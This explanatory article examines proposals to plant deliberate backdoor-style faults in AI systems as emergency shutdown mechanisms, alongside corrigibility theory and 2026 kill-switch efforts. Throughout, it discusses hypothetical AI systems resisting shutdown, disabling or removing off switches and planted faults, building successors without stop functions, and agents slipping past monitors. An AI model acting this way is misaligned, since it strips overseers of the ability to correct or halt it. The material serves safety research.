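# A deliberate weakness as a safety backstop in fully inspectable machines

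## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A planted weakness is a fault that engineers deliberately put into an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that they can later use it to stop or disable the system. It is a type of kill switch, which is any mechanism, inside or outside a running system, that halts the system on command. Most kill switches are working parts, like the emergency stop on a lathe, but a planted weakness halts the system by making it malfunction.

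The simplest form of the proposal starts with an "inspectable" machine, meaning one whose internal workings its engineers can read and explain well enough to predict what a change to those workings will do. The engineers add one fault that they know how to exploit and keep a record of its trigger, the input or signal that activates it. They then leave the fault alone and rely on their other safeguards. A key holder, meaning a person or body able to activate the fault, sends the trigger only if those safeguards fail and the system becomes dangerous.

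*Backdoors might be good for AI safety* (2024), a post on a personal blog, explicitly proposes a deliberate weakness for language models. The model would be trained so that a few preselected pieces of text force it to run code that ends its own execution. The post is tentative (it opens with "Not literally. But maybe") and devotes much of its short length to limitations. Stephen Casper's Achilles heel hypothesis, a related but more theoretical idea, holds that even a very capable system could have stable flaws that lead it to make bad decisions.

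### Why a power button might not be enough

A power button may be enough to shut down a system in one building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall for the September 2026 *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable". He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

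Part of the difficulty is physical. Large AI systems run on many machines in many places, and their data centres keep backup systems to save work during an outage, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Cutting one power supply may therefore change very little.

The design of AI agents adds to the problem. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that calls the model and uses its output. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a USA TODAY report of September 2026, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can call another company's. Nguyen says a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code, small enough to run almost anywhere, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That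 conclusion looks too strong, because a harness can do nothing without a model, so model providers acting together could also stop it. They would have to include foreign companies, though, and could do little about models that people run on their own hardware.

Even if pulling one plug would shut the system down, the system may have reason to keep people away from it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee. The machine fails if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has reason to disable its off switch first. It doesn't need to fear death, and almost any definite objective would give it the same reason. Conitzer concludes that safety plans may fail if they wait for signs of dangerous capability before shutting the system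 down, because by the time anyone sees the signs, the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown.

Such a machine lacks what researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. For example, a corrigible coffee machine would let its owner switch it off halfway to the kitchen. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the original definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives to resist. The researchers wanted a system that would shut down safely when someone pressed a button, would neither block the press nor provoke it, and would pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it created. None of the designs they examined in 2014 met all of these conditions.

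A planted weakness addresses some of these worries better than others. It is attractive against a system that resists shutdown, because it does not depend on the system's cooperation, and a system that doesn't know about the fault cannot set out to disable it. It helps less against wide distribution. Unlike a wall plug, the fault travels with every copy of the model, but the key holder still has to get the trigger to each copy. *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* concedes that this would be as hard as tracking the copies down. The fault would also have no effect on a substitute model from another company.

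### Stop mechanisms in 2026

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from Axios, describes the layered measures companies have in place so far. OpenAI rewrote its response procedure after an incident in which its agents got past their intended controls. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, and responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. CyberScoop reports instead that staff receive the alert within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues pause the work automatically. The difference matters because only an automatic pause works when nobody answers the alert. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as a goal, so people presumably remain part of the procedure for now.

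Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but puts more weight on testing whether the monitors notice sabotage. Axios reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A stop procedure triggered by an alert won't start if the monitoring misses the attack.

Other tools cut off what an agent needs to act. Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. Security specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* similarly advise giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and revoking them at the first sign of trouble. The article also mentions Nvidia's Sentry, a hardware-level product from late September 2026 meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their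 boundaries.

Switches built into chips are mostly still proposals. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message each minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. Anthony Aguirre argues in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that software measures alone cannot keep highly capable systems under control. He says his institute has already prototyped hardware controls, but his statement is advocacy and gives no test results.

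In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. IT Brew reports that it would require any company that builds a system of the highest capability to remain technically able to halt it. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", and on 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches. A company that had a switch might still not use it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and Vermeer doubts that a company would ever find it rational to press the button unless the law made it liable for failing to.

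None of these mechanisms relies on a fault in the model. Those that stop a system on command are documented, visible off switches, or plans for them, that work as normal functions of the equipment. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), a benchmark study, distinguishes internal from external AI kill switches. An internal switch modifies the agent itself and so needs privileged access to the model, as when a developer retrains a model to halt at a certain command. An external switch acts only through what the agent takes in from its environment, as when a website owner puts a halt instruction on a page for visiting agents to read. A planted weakness has features of both, because installing it takes privileged access but triggering it may take only a way to get an input to the system. That would make it convenient to use in an emergency, but equally so for a thief who had learned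 the trigger.

### How a fault can act as a switch

The proposal's technical ideas come from research on attacks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker corrupts the training of an image classifier so that adding a small square of white pixels (the trigger) to a picture makes the classifier produce whatever label the attacker chose. NIST adds that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would disturb the system's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Engineers who planted a backdoor for safety would also want a rare trigger, because a common one would halt the system when it should have kept running.

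An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to exploit a model without altering the model. For example, a few changes to a photograph, too slight for a person to notice, can lead a classifier to label a cat as a dog.

*Backdoors might be good for AI safety* states both ideas formally. Let f be the model and θ its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let D be the training data, a collection of pairs (x, y) of an input and the correct output. The engineers write a second collection, D′, with any outputs they like. A backdoor for D′ exists if there are new parameters θ′ such that

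f(x; θ′) = y for every pair (x, y) in D and in D′.

For a shutdown fault, D′ would pair a rare string of text with a command that ends the program. In the adversarial case, θ stays fixed, and the task is to find a change δ(x) to each input, no larger than some small bound ε, such that f(x + δ(x); θ) = y for every pair (x, y) in D′.

The definition of a backdoor requires less than people would want from a safety device. It specifies the model's output only on the training data and the chosen triggers, so a model could satisfy it and still halt on a sentence that merely resembles a trigger. A shutdown command in a language model's output also has no effect until the harness executes it. The scheme therefore depends on a harness that will execute the command, which a runaway agent might not have.

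A planted weakness is easily confused with an accidental bug, a declared off switch or a general limit on capability. An accidental bug may disable a system just as thoroughly, but nobody chose it, and the system's makers may not know where it is or what triggers it. Some cases are borderline. If engineers found a natural adversarial example that halted their model and decided to leave it in place, they would have adopted a weakness without planting one. When a declared off switch stops a system, the system is working correctly. Secrecy does not fully separate an off switch from a planted weakness, since a company could announce that its model contains a planted weakness and withhold only the trigger. A general limit on capability, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, makes a system weaker all the time, whereas a planted weakness is supposed to leave it at full strength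 until someone sends the trigger.

Conitzer's proposal is closely related. He would give the system the primary goal of being shut down and place it inside a deliberately weak inner sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with an off switch just outside. Any system capable enough to be worrying should be able to break out, so one that became too powerful would promptly switch itself off. This scheme works only if the system knows about the weakness in its sandbox and exploits it, whereas a system's knowledge of its own planted weakness could ruin the scheme that relies on it.

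### Systems that people write and systems that people train

The phrase "putting in a fault" suggests that the machine is like ordinary software, which, as Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, does what it does because a human specifically programmed it. An engineer can give an ordinary program a hidden stop by adding a line that compares the input with a secret string and halts if they match. The engineer can then trace which parts of the program lead to that line and what happens after it.

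To make a neural network, developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of internal connections, or weights, until the network performs its task well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". When one goes wrong, an engineer cannot trace the fault to a line of code.

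Attackers can plant a backdoor in a network without understanding it, by training it on the right examples. Understanding matters when the backdoor is meant as a safeguard, because engineers then have to justify the claims that the trigger will halt the system in circumstances nobody tested, that nothing else will halt it, and that the rest of the system's behaviour is unchanged. An engineer can often support such claims about a written program by reading it, but with a trained network must mostly run tests and extrapolate from the results. The proposal therefore assumes a machine closer to a written program, or at least a trained network that people have learned to read nearly as well, and any doubt about that assumption also applies to the proposal.

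Three objections to the proposal recur. First, the fault may disappear when the system changes, fail to work in an emergency, or trigger when nothing is wrong. Second, an attacker, or the machine itself, may find the weakness and use or remove it. Third, everyone who depends on the system would also depend on the honesty and judgement of the designers who kept a way to disable it.

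## The case for planting a weakness

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper (2020) proposes the Achilles heel hypothesis, that an agent can be highly successful at pursuing its goals and still make obviously irrational decisions when an adversary puts it in the right situation. He thinks this could be true even of a superintelligent agent, meaning one that surpasses human ability. His hypothesis counters an obvious objection to planting a weakness, which is that no weakness could survive in a machine capable enough to need one, because a machine far more capable than a person ought to recognize any bad choice that a person can.

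Casper's reasoning comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Rival decision theories disagree only in rare situations, so an agent could follow a flawed one through years of successful work without exposing the flaw. Casper says his argument would be refuted if someone showed that people could rarely or never build a system of human-level generality with this kind of flaw.

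A weakness counts as an Achilles heel if it meets four conditions. Implantability means engineers can introduce it through design or training. Stability means it stays in the system over time. Impairment means it causes failures in certain unusual situations, and subtlety means it does little or no harm to performance in typical ones.

These conditions nearly specify a planted weakness, but the impairment condition requires only that the agent fail, not that it stop, and none of the conditions limits who can cause the failure. A flaw that led a machine to hand its money to any stranger with the right puzzle would satisfy all four.

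### Weaknesses for containment and weaknesses to avoid

Casper separates weaknesses that might help people contain a system from those that would merely cause unwanted failures. One of his candidates for containment is an agent's belief that it is probably inside a simulation, run by people who would switch it off for misbehaving. This belief gives the agent a reason to behave. Casper compares it to an off switch that the agent believes in and cannot block, but adds that the belief might fade if no simulator ever intervened. The belief also only deters misconduct, and would not stop an agent that had already lost its fear of the simulators.

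A candidate from mathematical logic looks more like a trigger. Suppose an agent performs an action whenever it has a proof that it will, and can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem says that if a sufficiently strong logical system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. Let X be "this agent shuts down". The agent can prove the "if" statement because it describes the agent's own behavior, so by the theorem there is a proof of X, and an agent that encounters this proof shuts down. Unfortunately, the same argument works for every other action, and the agent might find such a proof on its own. An agent willing to act against proofs about its own actions doesn't have this weakness.

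Other weaknesses look more like plain liabilities. In one of Casper's examples, an agent holds one of two envelopes, each containing at least $8, and knows that one holds twice as much as the other. It reasons that if its own envelope holds X dollars, the other is equally likely to hold 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X. It therefore expects to gain at least $2 by switching and will pay $1 to do so. After switching, it will pay again for the same reason. The agent makes this mistake because it refuses to assume anything in advance about how much money the envelopes are likely to hold. Casper warns that this refusal could also distort the agent's ordinary statistical work or lead it into contradictions with unpredictable effects.

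Casper allows that even a tendency to make bad bets could help with containment, if the agent lost things its overseers wanted it to give up. His summary table, however, marks containment potential for only three of nine weaknesses: the simulation belief, the logical pitfalls and corrigibility. He includes corrigibility because accepting shutdown usually works against the agent's own goals, although most engineers would call it a design aim rather than a fault. In the comments on his plain-language summary, *The Achilles Heel Hypothesis for AI*, he says the hardest part of the project, once he had his framework, was "trying and failing" to find interesting new containment uses for most of the weaknesses. His paper therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that capable agents can be exploitable than to the claim that engineers should make them so.

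### A game the agent always loses

The claim about exploitability is easiest to see in a game Casper describes between an agent and a predictor who has the agent's source code. The agent may pick one of two boxes. Before each round, the predictor uses a model of the agent to predict which box it will pick, then puts −1 in that box and +3 in the other.

Suppose the agent uses causal decision theory, which recommends the action that would cause the best outcome. It treats the contents of the boxes as settled, since nothing it does now can change them. If it thinks each box equally likely to hold the loss, it values either box at

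½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = +1.

It therefore plays, and loses 1 because the predictor has foreseen its choice. Over 100 rounds, it expects to gain 100 but loses 100.

The agent would play no matter what odds it assigned. If it assigns probability p to the loss being in box A, then box A seems to be worth 3 − 4p and box B 4p − 1. These values always add up to 2, so at least one box always looks worth 1 or more, and the offer is least tempting at even odds. Repeated losses would not stop it from playing. It may become certain that the predictor is always right, but it considers only what is in the boxes now, not what its choice reveals about them. An agent with the same certainty that took this evidence into account would value both boxes at −1 and decline to play.

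Casper also suggests how engineers might train an agent to choose this way. An agent that learns only from what actually happened will tend to notice which choices go with good results. He argues that if the agent also learns during training what reward the other choice would have given, it will tend towards causal decision theory. In the game, engineers would show the agent after every round that the box it left behind held +3.

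To stop a dangerous machine with this game, the key holder would need a very good predictor. If the predictions are right in a fraction q of rounds, the agent averages 3 − 4q a round, so it loses only when q is above 75 per cent. Reaching that level would probably take an up-to-date copy of the machine and a record of its inputs, which the makers of a runaway system might not have.

The machine would also have to lack any randomness the predictor could not foresee. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) makes this point with an old puzzle in which Death predicts whether a traveller will flee to Damascus or Aleppo and waits in that city. A traveller who chooses by a coin toss that Death cannot predict has a chance of escape. In Casper's game, the same coin would cut the predictor's success rate to one half, and the agent really would gain an average of 1 a round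 at the key holder's expense.

The machine would also have to lose more money or computing time in the game than it acquired elsewhere, or the bets could not exhaust it. And it would have to keep to the rules. Casper raises this as the first of two general objections to containment by bad bets, since a sufficiently powerful agent could take what it wanted from both boxes. He suggests building respect for the rules into the agent's goals, which he considers easier than giving it human-compatible goals in general. He may be right, but engineers who could do that could perhaps also make the machine obey an order to shut down.

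He also objects that the trick may be unnecessary. The agent plays because it expects a reward, so its overseers could get the same behaviour by offering it a real one.

Even a weakness that met all these demands might not last. Casper says a system could overcome some weaknesses by learning about them, perhaps from his paper, or could build a successor without them. For example, an agent that uses causal decision theory can work out before a game begins that it would do better with a different theory, and rewrite itself to use that theory. Casper concludes that most Achilles heels are not stable by default in systems that create other systems.

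Philosophers still disagree about whether games like this could take place. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a similar game that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the seller has put $3 in each box he predicted the buyer would not choose. A buyer who thinks the chosen box has an even chance of holding $3 expects to make 50 cents but loses $1. The 2026 paper suggests investigating whether such a situation is impossible to realise. If it is, this weakness would be useless as a stop mechanism, however capable the agent.

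A commenter on Casper's summary proposed using such puzzles more directly, as "philosophical landmines". These would be problems that are simple to state but take infinite computation to solve, and people would keep the best ones unpublished as a last defence. Another commenter replied that a machine vulnerable to them would probably come across one without help, and that the machine to worry about is the one they don't slow down. This reply is convincing for weaknesses in a general style of reasoning, but less so for an arbitrary fault, such as a reaction to one meaningless string of text, because a machine could reason well for years without encountering that string.

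### A backdoor as an emergency switch

Alan Chen proposes an arbitrary fault of this kind in *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*. He argues that there are no guarantees about how current models will behave, even when someone tries to shut them down. But an attacker who has planted a backdoor has one piece of the model's behaviour that, Chen writes, "they can control deterministically". He suggests that developers give themselves the same control, so they could stop the model without having to persuade it or win a game against it.

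*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors. The paper studies federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. Planting the backdoor requires a change to the model's parameters no larger than a constant times the change to the input in an adversarial example. Since nobody knows how to make models generally robust to adversarial examples, suitable backdoors should usually exist.

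Wang and colleagues also planted weaknesses, in one case making an image classifier label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Across their tasks, controlling between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the users was enough for attackers to succeed. Developers who plant a weakness in their own model control all of its training, so they should find it easier.

Chen's boldest claim is that even a model with full access to its own parameters could not detect the backdoor. He bases this on a proof by Wang and colleagues that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But an NP-hard problem may still be easy in a particular case, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that their backdoors withstand every defence. Chen's argument is also in some tension with the idea of an inspectable machine, since he recommends backdoors partly because people cannot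 read models well. If engineers could read a model well enough to vouch for a planted fault, the model might read itself well enough to find it.

He also suggests using the same mechanism to force the model to run a check. For example, if developers had a test that could detect lying, they could include the trigger with every input to make the model run the test each time it produced an output. Because this trigger would be in constant use, unlike an emergency switch, developers would quickly find out if it stopped working.

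Besides the problem of finding every copy, Chen worries about a model that has split its parameters across many machines, because a trigger would then shut down one portion at best. This may be too pessimistic, since a network that has lost some of its layers usually produces nothing useful until something replaces them. A model that kept spare parts, however, could recover.

Retraining is a more serious difficulty. Chen concedes that backdoors, even if hard to detect, are easy to erase by resetting or retraining the parameters. A model that improved itself might therefore lose its backdoor without the backdoor ever being detected. He suggests that adversarial examples could be more versatile, since engineers can search for a new one in the finished model even if they had no influence over its training. But they would then be relying on a weakness they had found rather than planted.

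The third limit is accidental activation. To reduce this risk, Chen proposes choosing triggers from text that hardly ever appears in normal English, following the "edge-case" inputs of Wang and colleagues. They define an edge case as an input whose probability is above zero but no greater than some small number p, and they exclude inputs that never occur because defenders can recognise them more easily. A string that nobody ever writes is the least likely to activate the weakness by accident, but it is also the easiest for a filter or a resisting machine to notice and block.

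### Backdoors as marks of ownership

Engineers had put backdoors to constructive use before Chen's post, though for commercial reasons. A company that sells a neural network cannot easily stop the buyer from copying it. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed that the company train a backdoor into the network and later use it to prove where a copy came from.

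They gave 100 abstract images random labels, such as "automobile", and trained image classifiers on them alongside the ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories, a classifier trained this way from the start classified 93.81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.42 per cent for one without the mark. It gave the assigned label to all 100 abstract images, while the unmarked classifier did so for only 7. On a test with 100 categories, the mark lowered ordinary accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

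To be able to claim a copy later, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels. The commitment keeps them secret and prevents the owner from changing them. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment before a judge, who checks that the suspect network gives the images their assigned labels.

Adi and colleagues use a formal definition that quantifies two of Casper's conditions. A backdoored model may err on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs (subtlety) and may miss the assigned answer on at most a fraction ε of the triggers (impairment). These limits on average error are strict enough for a mark of ownership but, like Chen's definition of a backdoor, too lenient for a shutdown fault.

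The scheme also shows that using a secret trigger exposes it. Once the owner has revealed the images, anyone who sees them can retrain the network on them and remove the mark. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors and revealing a different one each time, up to the number that the network can hold without losing accuracy. Developers who tested a shutdown trigger in a drill would also need spares, because anyone able to read the system's inputs would then have the trigger they used.

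Most of the marks survived further training in the 2018 tests, but other researchers soon looked for ways to defeat them. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) studies how to evade such marks, though it names ownership marking as a good use of backdoors, and *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) studies how to remove the marks. The precedent shows that a fault can be useful to a system's makers and have almost no effect on normal operation, but it does not involve a system that has to stop in an emergency.

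### Weak links in nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a precedent with much higher stakes. A modern weapon contains everything it needs to detonate, so its designers must make sure that a plane crash or a fire cannot set it off. They do this partly by including a component designed to fail.

Alton Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) explains the method used at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on weapon safety. Designers enclose the parts essential to detonation behind a barrier that keeps electrical energy out. Switches called strong links let energy through only after they receive a special signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A fierce enough fire will eventually destroy the strong links, so designers also put a weak link behind the barrier. The weapon cannot detonate without this part, which fails permanently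 before the barrier does.

In an example from Donnell's slides, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C), while the strong link holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C). The strong link keeps the weapon safe until the capacitor fails, and by the time the strong link might let energy through, the weapon can no longer work. The wide gap between the two temperatures presumably leaves a margin for a fire that heats one side of the weapon first.

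The history supports planting a weakness deliberately rather than hoping that parts will happen to fail safely. According to Donnell, early designers assumed that in an accident soldered joints would come apart or a short circuit would make the weapon a dud. Later tests found that parts behaved unpredictably in such conditions, and that some short circuits could lead to more dangerous faults. An older kind of safety switch was also unreliable. In his slides, Donnell lists 25 that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction or human error.

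The US government now requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million per credible accident. Donnell says that no number of destructive tests could establish this, because there are too many possible accidents. Designers instead rely on physical properties, such as a material's melting point, that make the failure predictable. Advocates of a planted weakness could make the same kind of argument about an inspectable machine.

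The comparison has limits even if the machine doesn't resist. Heat triggers a weak link directly, whereas a planted weakness works only if a key holder notices the danger, decides to act and delivers a message. The damage to a burnt-out capacitor is also permanent, but a halted program may start again from a backup. Some of Donnell's suggestions for future weapons are closer parallels, such as a missile that destroys itself when it veers off course and a warhead that does so when an unauthorised person tampers with it.

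The comparison fails altogether when the danger comes from something that pursues a goal. Unlike a fire, a machine that resisted shutdown might search for its planted weakness and remove it. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Surety* makes the same distinction between safety in abnormal environments, such as accidents, and security and control of use in malevolent ones. Weak links belong to the first category, while a planted weakness that must work against an unwilling machine belongs to the second. Donnell could publish the temperature at which his example capacitor fails without making any weapon more likely to detonate in a fire, but developers who published their trigger would tell the machine, and everyone else, exactly what to look for.

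## Two rival views: a declared off switch, or no planted fault

Engineers would have to know a great deal about a machine to plant a reliable fault in it. A critic can therefore object that the planted weakness looks redundant if the engineers can use that knowledge to correct the machine's aims, or to build an ordinary off switch that the machine won't try to disable.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, come close to this argument, although they do not discuss planted faults. They argue that if a toaster burns the bread, its designers should not add a cooling part to counteract the heat. They think it similarly unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would rather remove its reason to resist, partly because a machine more intelligent than its designers might get around limits they had thought solid.

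The argument works better for the off switch than for the machine's aims. Engineers who can read a machine's workings may learn what it is trying to do and exactly which part to break, yet still be unable to write down a good goal for it. But a team that can install a hidden way to stop the machine can surely install a visible one, so it has to explain what the hidden one adds.

Proponents can reply that a planted weakness adds protection against engineers' mistakes. Engineers fit relief valves to boilers they have designed not to overheat, and they could likewise plant a weakness in a machine they believe they understand, in case they are wrong.

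This reply succeeds only if the mistake that makes the machine dangerous leaves the fault working. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has a 1 in 100 chance of turning dangerous and the fault has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if a single misunderstanding causes both, the chance is still 1 in 100, so the fault adds no protection.

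If engineers understood perfectly how a machine computes but gave it a badly chosen goal, the trigger would probably still halt it. But if their tools missed a whole region of the machine, that region might contain both an unwanted goal and a way to keep running after the trigger arrives. A planted weakness therefore protects well against a badly chosen goal but much less well against a failure of inspection, which is the error that proponents emphasise in their reply.

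The weak link in a nuclear weapon largely avoids this problem, because heat will destroy it even if the designers have misunderstood the rest of the circuit. A fault in software has no such physical basis. A separate team could make the fault somewhat more independent by designing and checking it with different tools, but both teams might still overlook the same thing.

### What a declared switch requires

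A declared switch has a difficulty of its own, which is that the machine can know about it. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible machine to do more than accept correction, and say it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds new systems. To make the problem manageable, they study a machine with a single shutdown button, and set five conditions for its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes:

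1. It gives the machine an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the machine no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the machine no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the machine an incentive to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the machine pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design combines two formulas, U<sub>N</sub> for normal work and U<sub>S</sub> for shutdown. The machine uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if someone does. The two are hard to balance. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from normal work. If shutting down after a press earns only 4, the machine will give up as many as 6 points to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, the machine will try to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something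 alarming. Setting both at 10 works only until the machine's prospects change. If it wins a lottery that helps its normal work, it will again try to keep people away from the button.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction, called utility indifference, that the machine recalculates for each action it considers. If someone presses the button, the machine receives

U<sub>S</sub> + (expected U<sub>N</sub> without a press − expected U<sub>S</sub> with a press).

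With the correction, the machine gets the same utility on average whether or not there is a press, so it has no reason to give anything up to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction is fixed by then and the machine can affect only U<sub>S</sub>.

But the correction also compensates the machine for damage to its own off switch. For example, the machine might be writing software to run heavy equipment on a building site. Adding a stop function would take a little extra effort, and leaving it out would make a shutdown go badly. Because the correction makes up for any loss in the shutdown case, the machine leaves the function out to save the effort, which violates the fourth condition.

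In a second failure, the correction gives the machine a reason to have itself switched off. Suppose the machine earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine expects 10 without a press. The correction gives it the same expectation with a press. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not make heads more likely.

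Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) offers a repair called causal indifference. The machine scores each plan twice, once as if someone outside had set the instruction to "continue" and once as if they had set it to "stop", and adds the results. The arm no longer helps, because the machine ignores any evidence the instruction gives about the coin. Leaving out the stop function now lowers a plan's score in the "stop" calculation, so the machine avoids building systems that won't shut down. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that some obedient course of action exists and that the machine's plan leaves the human able to call for a shutdown when needed.

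*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all five conditions across a broad class of problems in which the machine can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. The proof does not rule out designs that do not maximise a single total.

The conditions are also open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since people might want a machine to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also makes the right behaviour depend on the circumstances. Soares and colleagues give a reason for this with the example of a machine that is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely might keep part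 of the machine running for days.

A planted weakness that stayed secret from the machine would achieve the purpose of every original condition except the fourth, because a machine designing a successor has no reason to include a fault it doesn't know about.

### Why a machine might welcome a veto

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the robot's uncertainty explicit by having chance set the action's value, which only the human knows.

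Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot gains 4 points by accepting a veto, because the human will stop it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. Even if the robot were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, waiting would be worth 9.9 points and acting 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

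The result assumes that the human can tell whether the action is good and will decide accordingly, and that the robot believes this. If the human instead makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the 60 per cent example, so the robot prefers to act at once if e is above 40 per cent. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, the limit is 1 per cent. With these symmetrical payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will wait only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself.

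Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a machine that wrongly judged its overseers to be as incapable as toddlers would reason the same way.

Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because too much doubt makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's use of the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn the human's wishes from that source and then decide for itself.

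The robot must also be unsure about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, expecting to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows more generally that a value-learning machine can break each of the first four shutdown conditions when its reward function contains errors. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can meet very demanding conditions.

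This supports the case for a planted weakness. If the machine obeys its off switch only because of its aims, a mistake in those aims may disable the switch when people need it. A planted fault that works regardless of the machine's aims would not fail for that reason.

A declared off switch also depends on human judgement. Conitzer observes that any method that leaves shutdown to people requires them to judge the system correctly and to act on that judgement, even when they are tempted to keep enjoying the system's benefits.

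### A machine that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose leaving the decision to the machine by making shutdown its only final goal and putting obstacles in the way. For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer to unlock it in return for useful work. The machine would work for access to the button, but if it learned to hack the safe, it would open it and switch itself off.

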